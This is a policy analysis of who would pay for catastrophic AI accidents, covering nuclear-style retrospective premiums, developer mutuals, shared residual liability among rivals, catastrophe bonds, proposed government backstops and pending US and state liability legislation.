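The companies also couldn't check these figures. Nobody knows what an unreleased model would have earned, and the leader would have an incentive to exaggerate. Even an honest estimate would leave out the harm to its competitive position. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is eight weeks ahead and delays alone by six has a two-week lead left. Compensation could replace the lost sales, but the company might not win back the customers and researchers who had gone to a rival in the meantime.

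The payments would also make the legal problem worse. Courts usually treat paying a competitor to stay out of a market as illegal per se, and developers would find it hard to explain a $720 million payment as safety research.

Developers could more easily share the cost of the work they do during a delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to security, monitoring and other safeguards, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Its rivals could help pay for some of that work if Anthropic shared the results, without agreeing on when anyone releases a model.

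## Could developers cover one another's catastrophic losses?

Suppose a developer's model causes $160 billion of damage and the developer can pay only $100 billion. The victims or the public would normally bear the other $60 billion, but several developers together might be able to cover it. No group of companies could cover a loss on the scale of COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Friedman, who cites that estimate, warns that someone could use AI to spread a deadlier virus. American nuclear operators already share the cost of accidents, and researchers have proposed two ways for AI developers to do the same.

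### How little insurance developers have

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic had agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright lawsuit. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that the report contained conflicting accounts of OpenAI's cover, so the true figure may be different. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) still relied on that report in May 2026, so OpenAI's current cover is unclear.

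Insurers hesitate because they have little reliable data on AI accidents and fear that the losses could be enormous. *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Dey, 2025) quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry broadly lacks "enough capacity for (model) providers". Specialised AI policies exist but mostly cover limited risks. One start-up's policy might pay out if an AI sales agent leaked a customer's personal details, according to Fortune (2025).

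Ordinary business insurance is also becoming less useful. The law firm Fenwick describes the end of "silent AI", meaning cover that existed only because a policy didn't mention AI. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an AI model that many customers depend on, at least while nobody can insure such losses properly. This would protect insurers, but a hospital that lost money from such a failure might be able to claim only from the developer.

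According to Dey, OpenAI had discussed putting investors' money into a captive, an insurance company that covers its owner, though Reuters couldn't immediately confirm this. If OpenAI put $5 billion into a captive, the money would be available for claims, and OpenAI's managers couldn't easily spend it on chips. But OpenAI would still be paying for its own accidents, and no outsider would have a financial reason to inspect its work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes requiring developers to carry catastrophe insurance, and a captive that covers only its owner wouldn't meet the requirement.

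### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage companies to build nuclear plants and to make sure that money would be available for the public after an accident. Because the Act covers the public's claims, ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. The Act now provides the following amounts for each accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

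| Who pays | Maximum | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's private insurers | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| The operators of 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| The same operators, through a 5 percent surcharge | $0.75 billion | About $16.3 billion |
| Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount | No fixed total |

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that the average plant paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for the first layer, which provides $500 million of cover. Operators pay for the second layer through retrospective premiums, which members of a pool owe only after one of them causes a large loss. This layer is now larger than the $13 billion figure that Trout and colleagues used.

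Suppose an accident causes $5.5 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurers pay the first $500 million. The operators divide the remaining $5 billion equally among the 95 reactors, which comes to $52.6 million each. A company with ten reactors owes $526 million. The rules limit payments to about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the company would take three years to pay.

The operator that had the accident pays the same amount per reactor as every other operator. Operators still have good reason to be careful, because they could lose an expensive power plant in an accident. But an operator's share of the public's losses doesn't depend on how safely it runs its plant, so careful operators get no discount.

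A promise to pay after a disaster is useful only if the companies can keep it. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026), each nuclear operator must show every year that it could pay. It can provide a bank's letter of credit, for example, or accounts showing that it could have the cash within three months. If it fails to pay after an accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can pay on its behalf and take a legal claim over its property until it repays. The NRC can suspend and eventually end the licence of an operator that could afford to repay but doesn't.

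The Act also makes it easier for victims to get money. An operator has to give up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to spend years proving it was careless. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and some did. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, though the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

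That experience is good evidence that the first layer works. The second layer is untested, because no American accident has exhausted the plant's own insurance. It might also be too small for the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. A similar American accident would count as three incidents for the retrospective premiums, but the operators and insurers would owe only about $47.8 billion.

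All the money the nuclear scheme provides for a single incident would cover just over a quarter of the $60 billion shortfall in the AI example. Five developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the reactor operators' $15 billion. A company with 19 reactors already has an obligation of about that size. But the American government doesn't license frontier models, so it couldn't threaten to revoke the licence of a developer that refused to pay.

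An AI scheme would also need a rule for who has to join. Nuclear operators don't pay retrospective premiums for reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity, even if the same plant has several of them. A reactor's output is easy to measure, but a small AI company might adapt someone else's model into something as dangerous as the original.

### An insurer that the developers own

NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual insurer, dates from 1980. It mainly covers operators' own losses, such as plant damage, decontamination costs and income lost while a plant is closed, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*. It doesn't provide the Price-Anderson layers that compensate the public. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that owners might be unable to pay to clean up their own sites, so it now requires at least $1.06 billion of cleanup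 insurance at each site. NEIL is the only insurer that provides it.

NEIL aims to be able to cover two accidents that each reach its policies' maximum, according to AM Best, a credit-rating agency that rated it "excellent" in June 2026. If its reserves weren't enough, NEIL could charge members a retrospective premium of up to ten times their annual premium, though it has never done so. Members must have a good credit rating or put up collateral so that they can pay this charge. NEIL can also pass some losses to outsiders through a pool run by American Nuclear Insurers, which reinsures NEIL's property risks.

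Four AI developers could set up a similar mutual. Suppose each pays $500 million a year, and the mutual can demand ten times that amount from each member after an accident. If one member causes the $160 billion accident in the first year and goes bankrupt, the mutual has $2 billion of premiums and can collect $5 billion from each of the other three. That makes $17 billion, which still leaves victims $43 billion short.

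Ten years without a claim would raise the total to $35 billion, ignoring investment income and running costs. Reaching $60 billion would take more than 22 years. By comparison, AEGIS, a mutual for the energy industry, had a surplus (assets minus liabilities) of about $3.5 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Review*.

A mutual could still be valuable if it made an accident less likely. NEIL employs nuclear engineers who help members prevent losses. An AI mutual could likewise inspect developers' security, test their models and refuse to cover a company that ignored its advice. Trout and colleagues argue that mutuals have the best record of combining lasting financial protection with effective private oversight. Members own the insurer, so they benefit if it funds safety research or finds a weakness before there is a claim.

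A mutual may also be more dependable after a disaster. Insurers quickly stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the lack of cover grounded aircraft and halted large construction projects. An AI mutual would have little reason to drop its members, because they would be its only customers, though it might have to charge them much more.

Trout's 2024 proposal would make insurance compulsory, and he suggests a mutual as one way to provide it. Victims of a catastrophic accident could sue only the developer, so that several companies wouldn't have to insure against the same claim. He would cap the developer's liability well above what it could normally pay, but doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful. He thinks they would instead do less of the activity that creates the risk.

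Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly because developers can be overconfident. The companies that most underestimate a danger are likely to invest most aggressively, and may therefore lead the race. Even if their executives don't expect an accident, they would have to account for a $500 million insurance bill due in January. Compulsory cover would also keep safer companies in the pool even if they thought their premiums were too high.

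*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that an insurer improves safety only if its inspections and advice more than make up for the moral hazard that insurance creates. It concludes that a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, could achieve this for a few large developers, but that they are unlikely to set one up unless the law requires it.

The evidence for this comes largely from industries that insurers understand much better than AI. Trout's employer could also profit from new insurance requirements, although he would prefer that an insurer owned by the developers cover the worst accidents.

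In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed including a mutual in a "coverage tower", the insurance industry's name for layers of cover. In their hypothetical tower, private sources would pay first and the government would cover the excess, in proportions they call illustrative. They consider three private sources of money: a mutual, bonds sold to investors, and mandatory payments from the rest of the industry when a developer can't pay. Traditional insurers would contribute expertise and some of the money, but probably not most of it.

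Trout and colleagues expect insurance to develop first for businesses that use AI agents. They think it could reach billions of dollars per business by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. A mutual could then use the same tests and incident records to assess developers.

### A duty to pay what a rival can't

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which other frontier developers would have a legal duty to pay what the developer responsible for a catastrophe can't. Each company's contribution would depend on how risky it was. Developers would pay nothing in advance, so the rule would resemble a retrospective premium without an insurer.

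Friedman modelled the rule on insurance guaranty associations. When an American insurer goes bankrupt, the association collects money from other insurers to pay its customers' outstanding claims, up to certain limits. Under his rule, other AI developers would pay a bankrupt developer's victims.

In the $160 billion example, developer A is responsible for the loss, and B, C and D are its rivals. A court first has to find A liable. A then pays its $100 billion, and the other three divide the remaining $60 billion according to their risk weights. B owes $30 billion (50 percent), C owes $18 billion (30 percent) and D owes $12 billion (20 percent). The victims get the full $160 billion if everyone can pay.

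Each percentage point is worth $600 million, so B has a strong reason to lower its weight. Suppose the weights come from risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, and better security cuts B's score from 50 to 30. The scores now add up to 80, and B's share falls to 37.5 percent. It owes $22.5 billion, which is $7.5 billion less than before. If the chance of such an accident were 1 percent a year, the lower score would save B an average of $75 million a year.

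But the shortfall is still $60 billion, so C now owes $22.5 billion instead of $18 billion, and D owes $15 billion instead of $12 billion, although neither has become less safe. This weakens their reason to help B improve its security. They would still benefit if B became less likely to cause an accident of its own, but having to pay more of the cost of A's accident would cancel part of that benefit.

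If all three companies halved their scores, their shares wouldn't change. They would gain only from having fewer accidents to pay for. A regulator could reward them by basing each company's payment on a fixed safety standard instead of a comparison with its rivals, but then the payments might not add up to $60 billion.

The larger problem is that the same flaw could bankrupt two developers at once. Suppose A and B use the same vulnerable software, an attacker exploits it at both companies, and each company causes $160 billion of damage. B, like A, can pay $100 billion before it goes bankrupt. C and D then have to cover both companies' unpaid damages, still in a 30 to 20 proportion.

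| | Only A fails | A and B fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Total damage | $160 billion | $320 billion |
| Paid by the responsible companies | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Left for their rivals | $60 billion | $120 billion |
| B's share | $30 billion | Nothing, as B is bankrupt |
| C's share | $18 billion | $72 billion |
| D's share | $12 billion | $48 billion |

C and D each owe four times as much as before, because the bill has doubled and B can't pay. If C can pay only $50 billion, it goes bankrupt too and D's bill rises to $70 billion. A rule meant to compensate victims could therefore bankrupt companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

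A limit on each company's payments would prevent this chain of bankruptcies. With a limit of $30 billion each, C and D would pay $60 billion in total and probably survive. The victims would lose the other $60 billion unless someone else paid it. The nuclear scheme has a limit for each reactor, and an AI scheme would probably need one too.

If accidents were independent, two in the same year would be very rare. Four developers, each with a 1 percent annual chance of an accident, would see this about once in 1,700 years. That calculation is almost useless if developers can share a flaw, because the chance that two fail together then depends mostly on how often they share a weakness and how quickly they can fix it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to study these shared weaknesses before an accident reveals them.

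### Would rivals watch one another?

Friedman argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that a shared bill would give developers a reason to monitor each other and cooperate. The amounts could be large enough to give them that reason. Suppose A has a 1 percent chance each year of causing the $160 billion accident. A precaution would halve that chance but cost A $600 million a year, including the cost of releasing models later. Because A stands to lose only $100 billion, the precaution would save it an average of $500 million a year, so A would refuse it on financial grounds alone.

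B would save an average of $150 million a year, because it would otherwise owe $30 billion after the accident. It could offer A $120 million a year to take the precaution. A would then come out $20 million ahead and B $30 million ahead. C and D would free ride, saving $90 million and $60 million, but B would still have a reason to go ahead.

The calculation changes if B expects to profit from A's failure. Under one version of Friedman's rule, the rivals pay only after A has spent all its own money, and A might then have to close. If A's customers were worth $40 billion to B, B would gain $10 billion even after paying its $30 billion share. Keeping A in business would remove much of that gain, but it would also give A less reason to fear an accident.

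B would also struggle to monitor A's security and A's use of unreleased models, because A would be reluctant to reveal either to a competitor. A might exaggerate the cost of the precaution to get more money from B. If a payment came with a promise to delay a particular model, it could raise the same competition law problems as other agreements to slow down. Friedman suggests that the law creating the scheme could include an exemption for genuine safety agreements.

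The history of nuclear power only partly supports Friedman's argument. Rules from January 1977 required operators to guarantee that they could pay retrospective premiums, according to the eCFR. But operators didn't found INPO and begin inspecting one another until after Three Mile Island in 1979. The premiums were much smaller then, so a $30 billion liability might still have an effect. But the history suggests that sharing a small part of one another's bills may not be enough to make companies start serious monitoring.

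A mutual would make monitoring easier. It could add the cost of inspections to everyone's premiums, so C and D couldn't leave B to pay for them. Its own staff could examine A's security and give B a score without revealing how A trains its models. Friedman expects that developers would consider forming mutuals if his rule exposed them to rivals' accidents, as many large American law firms have done to insure themselves. A mutual could offer basic cover to developers that meet minimum standards and more cover to those that do better.

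Sharing losses would also give B, C and D a reason to help A fight the victims' claims, and perhaps to keep quiet about warnings that A had ignored, because they would owe nothing if a court found that A wasn't responsible. The nuclear rule that removes most legal defences would reduce this danger, as would independent investigators with access to A's records.

Friedman acknowledges that his scheme depends on ordinary liability rules. If courts rarely held developers responsible for AI accidents, their rivals would rarely have to pay, and developers would have little reason to monitor one another.

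### Objections to a small pool

Insurance usually works because most customers don't have an accident in any given year. A car insurer can use a million drivers' premiums to pay for the few thousand who crash. With only four developers, a pool has no unpaid damages to cover in most years and then owes $60 billion in a single year. If each developer has an independent 1 percent annual chance of causing such an accident, the pool faces a large bill about once every 25 years. That bill might come in the second year, long before the members had saved enough.

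Trout and colleagues see one advantage in having so few customers. An insurer can inspect each developer closely instead of building a system to assess thousands of companies. This is a good reason to expect better prevention, but a small pool still needs very rich members or outside money to pay for an accident that happens anyway.

An accident may also leave members much poorer. A disaster at A could frighten customers away from every AI company and make investors unwilling to lend to B. B might look able to pay $30 billion in June but be unable to raise $5 billion in July. Google could use profits from its other businesses, but a younger company might have only what its investors had already provided. NEIL's collateral rule addresses this problem, but collateral ties up money that a young developer wants to spend on computing power.

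The pool would also struggle to measure each developer's risk. It would have no long record of catastrophic AI accidents from which to calculate their likelihood, and models improve too quickly for old data to remain reliable. Trout expects insurers to study how accidents might happen, as they do for nuclear plants, and to rely on inspections instead of past claims. Trout and colleagues add that tests of new models can supply some of the missing information. Governments could also share summary scores from secret tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

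These methods could identify obvious carelessness, such as an unprotected copy of a model's weights. They are much less likely to show whether a company's risk weight should be 20 or 30 percent, a difference of $6 billion in the example. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue. He compares it to the formulas the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses to charge American banks for deposit insurance.

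Friedman's formula would be fairly easy to apply, but the factors he lists all measure a developer's size rather than how careful it is. A large developer with excellent security could owe more than a small one that leaves its models unprotected. B could lower its bill by training smaller models, but spending another $500 million on security wouldn't lower it unless the formula included an inspection. It might work better to set a basic charge according to size and let independent inspectors raise or lower it within limits.

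Inspections bring back the problem of secrecy, because a developer might refuse to show its most valuable research to an insurer that its rivals own. The mutual could hire inspectors who didn't work for any member, keep their reports confidential and show the other members only a score. But if A's score suddenly fell, B might still guess that A had a dangerous new model. The board would also need some independence, because B's representatives could vote to raise A's premium to slow A down.

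Even with perfect measurements, the scheme could be unfair to careful companies. D might have the best security in the industry and still owe $12 billion for an accident at A. Friedman's main reply is that someone has to bear the loss, and other developers are better placed than the public to prevent it. D might be able to pressure A to improve its security, which a hospital patient in Ohio can't do. D would also owe less than B because it is safer.

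This argument is stronger if D can influence A. If A refuses all inspections and ignores its rivals' complaints, D is in effect paying a penalty for being in the same industry. The law could give D more influence, for instance by letting the pool demand an inspection and charge A extra if it refused. An accident at A might hurt D's reputation anyway, but a few months of poor sales would be a much smaller loss than a $12 billion bill.

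Friedman also suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer responsible for the loss must repay. If A survived, it might repay D over 20 years, which would be fairer and give A more reason to be careful. But D's loan would be worth very little if A had already spent everything. Repayment therefore works best if the rivals pay before A goes bankrupt. Whoever writes the rule has to balance the rivals' chance of getting their money back against the risk of rescuing a careless company.

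### Selling the risk to investors

Developers could also pay investors to take some of the losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which normally holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a high rate of return each year. If a specified disaster occurs, some or all of the money goes towards the losses, and the investors don't get it back.

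This solves one problem with retrospective premiums, because the money is already there when the accident happens. If B goes bankrupt at the same time as A, the bond can still pay. There are also many more investors than frontier developers, so nobody has to bear the whole loss.

The protection is expensive. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and demand a total return of 10 to 14 percent. At those rates, covering the missing $60 billion would cost the developer $6 billion to $8.4 billion a year, five to seven times the expected loss. A retrospective premium costs nothing until there is an accident, although companies may have to pay for collateral or bank guarantees.

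AI Frontiers expects the market to start much smaller. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth $350–500 million, less than 1 percent of the $60 billion shortfall. AI Frontiers thinks the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only a twelfth of the shortfall. In the cyber insurance market, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

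Investors may be less interested in AI bonds than in hurricane bonds. A hurricane in Florida has little effect on world stock markets, but an AI disaster could make technology shares collapse just as the bondholders lost their money. AI Frontiers suggests investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That would help an individual investor, but someone else would have to take the other side of the bet.

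The bond also needs a precise rule for when it pays. Paying after a court judgment against the developer would be accurate, but victims might wait years. The bond could instead pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of computing power. That would be quicker, but the event might cause little damage, or a different kind of accident might cause terrible damage without meeting the definition. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into a protected account after the event and releasing it once a court confirms who was responsible.

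Bonds could also pay when AI accidents across the industry exceed a set total. Nobody would have to prove which developer caused each loss, but a careless company would share the cost of its accidents with the others. A mutual that charges every member the same premium has the same weakness.

Under the AI Frontiers proposal, independent assessors would rate each company's safety, and developers with better ratings would pay investors less, giving developers a reason to be more careful. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that might suggest the danger was greater than developers admitted. Trout and colleagues are more cautious because investors know far less about a model than its developer does. A high price might reflect this ignorance as much as the danger, and investors would still need someone to set standards and inspect the company.

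AI Frontiers calls for developers to publish details of their risks so that investors can judge the price for themselves. A developer might show more to a mutual's inspectors in private. The mutual could then sell a bond covering part of its members' losses, as reinsurers do for natural disasters. In the example where A and B fail together, a $5 billion bond would cut C's bill from $72 billion to $69 billion and D's from $48 billion to $46 billion.

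## What government support and liability protection exist or are proposed?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have promised to pay a frontier developer's damages or to rescue one that runs out of money. Governments help developers in smaller ways, by testing their models, buying their products and funding research. Legislators and researchers have also proposed rules for who should pay after an AI accident. Some would protect developers from lawsuits, and others would make them easier to sue.

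### What developers get now

The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluates some models before release, so their developers get safety work at public expense. The government's classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks could improve these tests, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that agencies lack workable arrangements for using it in evaluations. A good test result doesn't shift any liability to the government if the model later causes harm.

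Government contracts give developers revenue but don't normally shift their risk to the government. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A 1958 law lets some agencies promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work. Such a promise would give developers liability protection, but no frontier developer appears to have announced one. Government research funding, such as Britain's contribution to the Alignment Project, mostly goes to researchers outside these companies.

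The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 could help pay for some AI losses, although Congress didn't design it for them. Under the Act, the US government shares insurers' losses from certified acts of terrorism. These can include cyberattacks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. If terrorists used an AI model to shut down a power grid, insurers might get federal help with the claims. The July break-in at Hugging Face probably wouldn't have qualified, because no terrorist was behind it.

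China has gone further than the United States in supporting AI insurance. CSIS describes a national risk-reserve system that Beijing is building with state-controlled insurers and provincial pilot schemes. The system should help Chinese businesses adopt AI without bearing all the risk, which is different from promising to pay damages owed by model developers.

American developers get some protection from their own contracts, which often limit what they owe business customers. If a contract caps a developer's liability at $1 million and a faulty model costs a hospital $50 million, the hospital must cover the other $49 million. Its insurer may not reimburse it. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI losses from their policies, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April 2026. A patient who never signed the hospital's contract may still be able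 to sue the developer.

California has removed one possible defence in such a lawsuit. Under Assembly Bill 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, a developer can't escape liability by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously, Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025) reported. If a developer's agents broke into another company's systems, the developer couldn't use that defence, but the victim would still have to prove the rest of its case, including carelessness if it sued for negligence.

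### The 2025 dispute over a "backstop"

The Trump administration has publicly ruled out a financial rescue. In November 2025, OpenAI's Sarah Friar spoke of a federal "backstop" for data-centre spending. She then wrote on LinkedIn that the word had muddied her point and that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. She said she had meant that the private sector and government both had a part to play in building industrial capacity.

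The next day, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, posted: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he didn't think anyone had asked for a bailout, but that the administration wanted to make it easier to get permits and generate power.

OpenAI was still open to some public financing. In his post that day, Altman acknowledged that the company had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he distinguished from guarantees for its own data centres. In a letter to the White House the previous month, OpenAI had also asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres and related equipment. The credit would be worth $3.5 billion on a $10 billion project, making construction cheaper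 without committing taxpayers to repay loans.

The dispute was about financing, so it didn't settle who would pay after a catastrophe. Sacks's argument also works better for an ordinary business failure than for an accident. If OpenAI failed because it had built too many data centres, Google could take over its customers. But if one security flaw bankrupted two developers and left victims with $120 billion in unpaid damages, the surviving developers could replace the products without paying the victims. A social media post also doesn't bind Congress or a later president.

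### Nationalising a failed developer

In August 2026, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued for nationalising AI developers that fail. Like a bailout, this would keep a developer's models and staff together, but the public would then own the company instead of the old shareholders.

Nationalisation wouldn't necessarily help victims. In the earlier $60 billion accident, the developer and its insurer could together pay $25 billion. If the government took over the company but not its debts, it would own valuable models while the victims were still owed $35 billion. If it took over the debts as well, taxpayers would have to pay the $35 billion. A nationalisation law would therefore need to settle the victims' claims separately from the company's ownership.

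A government that took over a failing frontier developer might keep dangerous models secure during a bankruptcy, when a hurried sale could give them to a careless buyer. But it would have to decide what to do with the company, it would be competing with the developers it regulates, and it could lose the researchers who understood the models to one of those developers. No American law appears to provide for such a takeover.

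### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would let developers opt in to certification by a private body. The government would authorise and supervise several of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A certified developer would get protection from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for injury or damage) when a customer misused its model.

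Ball's proposal would shift losses away from developers without capping them. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital and caused $2 billion of damage, the hospital could sue the criminal, who almost certainly couldn't pay, but not the developer. The hospital and its insurer would bear the loss unless another public or private scheme covered it. The proposal wouldn't change civil rights and consumer protection claims, because Ball's certifiers would mainly check for risks of physical harm and property loss.

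Competition between certifiers could help developers find one with good technical methods, or one that is lenient. The law professor Gabriel Weil compares this danger to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities looked for agencies that would rate them generously. CSIS replies that state licences and conflict-of-interest rules would make AI certifiers more independent than the rating agencies were. Those safeguards should help, but a certifier could still lose a client by being too strict. CSIS also has an interest in the debate, because its paper was funded by Fathom, the non-profit that developed a closely related model of certification. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper.

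In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described an early draft of Senate Bill 813 as giving civil immunity for harms caused by certified AI. An early version of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, contains no safe harbour. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer could show a jury that an auditor had checked its model, but the jury could still find the developer careless. The law doesn't cap damages or require anyone to have an audit. CSIS's description of a safe harbour in SB 813 predates the signing.

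SB 813 mainly lets the state recognise qualified auditors, called independent verification organisations. Developers can pay these auditors at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state originally had until January 2028 to write the rules. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Newsom brought some deadlines forward by about a year and that his order raises the possibility of placing these auditors inside frontier companies.

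Connecticut has enacted a voluntary pilot scheme, starting in July 2027, that will give verification some weight as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would go much further. A verified developer would be presumed not liable for the harms its verifier had checked for, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or concealed a serious risk. The bill was still in committee in early August.

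### What Congress is considering

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal AI law differs from Ohio's position. OpenAI wrote that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and shouldn't give "blanket safe harbors", so the company responsible would remain liable. The blueprint proposes neither a cap nor a public fund.

This still leaves room for a narrower safe harbour. Khan notes that OpenAI didn't specify who could sue, how careful a developer would have to be, or whether following the federal rules would protect the developer in court. The blueprint therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI would owe a victim anything.

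OpenAI proposes requiring developers to hire an outside auditor every year and submit their most capable models for government testing before release. The testing centre could recommend changes but couldn't block a model, and a developer could release the model if the centre missed its deadline. Under the proposal, Congress would also override state laws that deal with the same frontier risks. Khan worries that Congress could remove working state rules years before the federal system was ready to replace them.

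The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments for developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

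The bill doesn't appear to cap damages or create a compensation fund, so the developer would still pay under ordinary law. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. But it preserves laws that apply to businesses generally, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. So a victim could still sue for negligence, and California's ban on the "autonomous AI" defence would probably survive.

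Under an earlier discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, developers could have been fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. A single violation lasting 90 days would have cost at most $90 million, less than two days' revenue for a company taking in $20 billion a year. Fines go to the government, so victims would need to win compensation separately.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of changes to the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep rules stricter than the federal ones, but she hadn't released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, December 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

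Two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and Trahan's CLAIM Act, would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. A law like this would give a company in Hugging Face's position a specific legal claim, so it wouldn't have to sue under older rules.

Senate negotiators have also worked on a broader draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft would require AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care"), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care would help victims much more if they could enforce it themselves than if only a federal agency could.

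None of these bills had become law by early December. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and are likely to press for frontier safety rules, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

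### Liability without proof of carelessness

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't be expected to prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

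The bill would apply if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The harm could come from one event or build up over 12 months. Below these thresholds, victims would have to rely on existing law. Hospitals and other businesses that use the model would be exempt from the new liability, and a developer couldn't use a contract to make them pay its share.

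The bill's joint and several liability could make one developer pay another's share of damages. Suppose Meta releases a model, another frontier developer adapts it, and the new version causes $10 billion of damage. If a court finds Meta 30 percent responsible, Meta might still have to pay the victims all $10 billion and then recover $7 billion from the other developer. If that developer is bankrupt, Meta bears the full $10 billion.

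The model bill doesn't appear to cap damages or require developers to buy insurance, unlike Trout's 2024 proposal. In the $60 billion accident, strict liability would make it easier for victims to win because they wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but the developer and its insurer would still have only $25 billion to pay them. No legislature appears to have enacted the bill.

### A federal layer above an industry pool

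CSIS proposes a federal backstop modelled on the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act. Private sources would cover roughly the first $500 million of a catastrophic loss. The AI industry would then pay up to a limit in the low tens of billions of dollars through charges collected after the accident, and the federal government would cover losses above that. CSIS takes these figures from Trout and colleagues' July 2026 report and considers them less important than the order of payment.

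With an industry limit of $20 billion, a $60 billion accident would cost private sources $500 million, the industry $20 billion and the government $39.5 billion, or about two-thirds of the loss. CSIS doesn't propose a limit on what the government would pay. It also leaves open whether the responsible developer would have to spend its own remaining money before the government paid. If the developer didn't have to, the scheme would in effect cap its liability.

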